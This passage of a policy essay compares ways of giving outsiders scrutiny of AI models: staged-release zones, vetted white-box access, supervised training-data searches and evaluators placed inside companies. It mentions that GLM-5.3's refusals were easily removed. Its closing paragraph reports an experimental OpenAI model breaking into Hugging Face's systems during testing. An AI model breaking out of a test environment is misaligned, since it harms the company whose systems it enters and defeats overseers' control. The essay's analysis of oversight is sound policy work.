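| White-box access for vetted researchers | The developer, or a regulator where the law provides for one | Usually findings, without the weights | Repeat tests by anyone, years later |
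| Supervised search of training data | The developer, or the parties to a lawsuit under a judge | Findings, often after the data's owner has reviewed them | Browsing without a question in mind, and training again on changed data |
| Evaluators inside the company | The company, unless a law says otherwise | Depends on the terms | Proof that doesn't rest on the evaluator's word |

### Staged release and the three zones

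The most detailed recent plan for staged release is the framework that Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, published with Z.ai in November 2026. Three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai, which makes open-weight models and has an interest in rules that let it go on releasing them. Tse and colleagues sort models into zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
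| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions with the safeguards removed | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures | Releases in stages, admits vetted researchers, limits access to certain uses, or hosts the model while deciding about the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line", such as serious help with biological weapons | Suspends release until it has evaluated the model again |

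To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer considers where people will run it, who might misuse it, and what it can do after hostile fine-tuning. The model has crossed the threshold if these factors together outweigh society's ability to withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues say open models should therefore reach each threshold at a lower level of ability than closed ones. That recommendation goes against Z.ai's commercial interest, which is some reason to take the framework seriously.

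But it gives no formula for combining the four factors and calls instead for "holistic judgment". The fourth is especially hard to apply. A model might be acceptable in a country with well-defended hospitals and dangerous in one without, but publishing it makes it available in both at once. A cautious developer would have to judge by the least prepared place where an attack could do serious damage.

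The yellow zone has a different problem, because it includes both lasting and temporary restrictions. Hosting a model or limiting who can use it keeps the developer in control for as long as it likes, whereas staged release usually ends with the weights online. Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a suitable release channel, citing Z.ai's own statement, but they don't say which zone it was in. GLM-5.3's refusals proved easy to remove, and under the framework, a model is ready for full release only if it would also be acceptable without its refusals. Z.ai may have concluded that GLM-5.3 met this standard, but outsiders need to see the evidence. If a developer later finds that a published model belongs in the red zone, it can only ask hosting sites and other companies to help limit the damage.

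A framework like this also binds only those who adopt it. Özcan and colleagues, who propose releasing models in tiers according to demonstrated safety, warn that one company can release, with hardly any testing, the kind of model another considers too dangerous to publish. They note that Meta released open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

Another plan would push companies towards publishing more. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting American laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In exchange, the laboratories would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. A fixed schedule would help people who build on the models, but it would also pressure evaluators to approve each one in time. The think tank admits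 that few models may be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

### White-box access for vetted researchers

A laboratory can let researchers examine a model's weights and activations on its own computers without letting them take a copy. Researchers can use most of the same methods this way as they use on published weights, and Tse and colleagues consider full access of this kind necessary for auditing an open-weight model before release. The technical obstacles are fairly modest. The harder problem is that a company probably won't invite people whose findings could embarrass it.

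Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to models with systemic risk, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree to publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish what they find. A company can provide access through an API, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. The Code doesn't require companies to give every evaluator white-box access, so a company could comply without letting them inspect the model's internals. The company also decides which applicants meet its criteria.

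Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company doesn't choose these experts. The Commission can also demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code. But it has to protect trade secrets, so the public may learn much less than the experts do.

Europe has a better arrangement for researchers who study social media. Under the Digital Services Act, a national regulator decides which researchers qualify, and the largest platforms must then give them data for studying risks to society. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and commit to making their results free to access. Applying the same procedure to model weights would mean the developer no longer chose who got access, but it would still exclude people not affiliated with a research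 organisation.

A vetting process could prevent studies like Cooper and colleagues' work on memorised books. They searched Llama for books by authors who were suing Meta, and they didn't have to ask the company's permission or agree to show it the results first.

### Searching training data under supervision

Lawsuits have tested supervised searches of training data. In 2024, The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI searched its training data on virtual machines that OpenAI provided. Their lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased their programs and results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not the original folder structure and file names, and the lawyers said it was no longer reliable enough to show where OpenAI had used the publishers' articles. They didn't claim that the erasure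 was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change that the publishers had requested.

Whatever the cause, the people searching the data relied on equipment provided by the company they were investigating. Someone searching Dolma 3 can keep the data and results on their own computer. An independent organisation could reduce this dependence by holding a copy of the company's data and running the searches itself. It could report how often a phrase appears and show a short extract, without letting anyone download the collection. That would be enough for an author checking whether the data includes their novel, or a test maker checking for leaked questions.

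For some material, a supervised search is better than publication. The organisations that checked Thiel's matches in LAION-5B could have done the same with a private dataset, with no public list of links for offenders to use. But then no outsider would have noticed the suspicious caption that prompted the investigation, because researchers usually have to apply for a supervised search and explain what they expect to find.

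It also can't replace retraining a model on changed data. The company would have to agree to run that experiment itself.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to admitting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same. These evaluators could watch a company test a model over months, instead of receiving a finished version shortly before launch. They could compare the published scores with the runs the company left out, or check whether staff had access to a private test's answers.

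The evaluators' independence depends on terms that a general pledge doesn't settle. The company could choose evaluators it finds agreeable, restrict what they see, delay their reports or end the arrangement. At large American banks, government examiners work on site year-round. The regulator assigns them, so the bank can't replace one it dislikes. But their findings are mostly confidential, so the public has to trust the regulator to act on them.

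The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June took a middle course. It would have required the largest AI companies to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Before releasing a model, the companies would also have had to disclose the risks they assessed and the results, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports. Although the auditors would have needed a licence, each company would still have picked and paid its own, as companies do with their accountants, so an auditor that found too many problems might have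 lost the client.

Restricted access would be more credible if a public body assigned the evaluators and they could publish a short conclusion without the company's approval. The company could still ask them to leave out trade secrets and instructions for causing harm. The evaluators would also need the right to say that the company had refused a request, since a report that covers only what the company chose to show can be accurate but misleading.

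Restricted access may be the only outside check on models that a company hasn't released. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July was experimental, so even a policy of publishing every finished model's weights would not have let outsiders examine it beforehand. An outside evaluator working at OpenAI could at least have asked how well the company had isolated the test.
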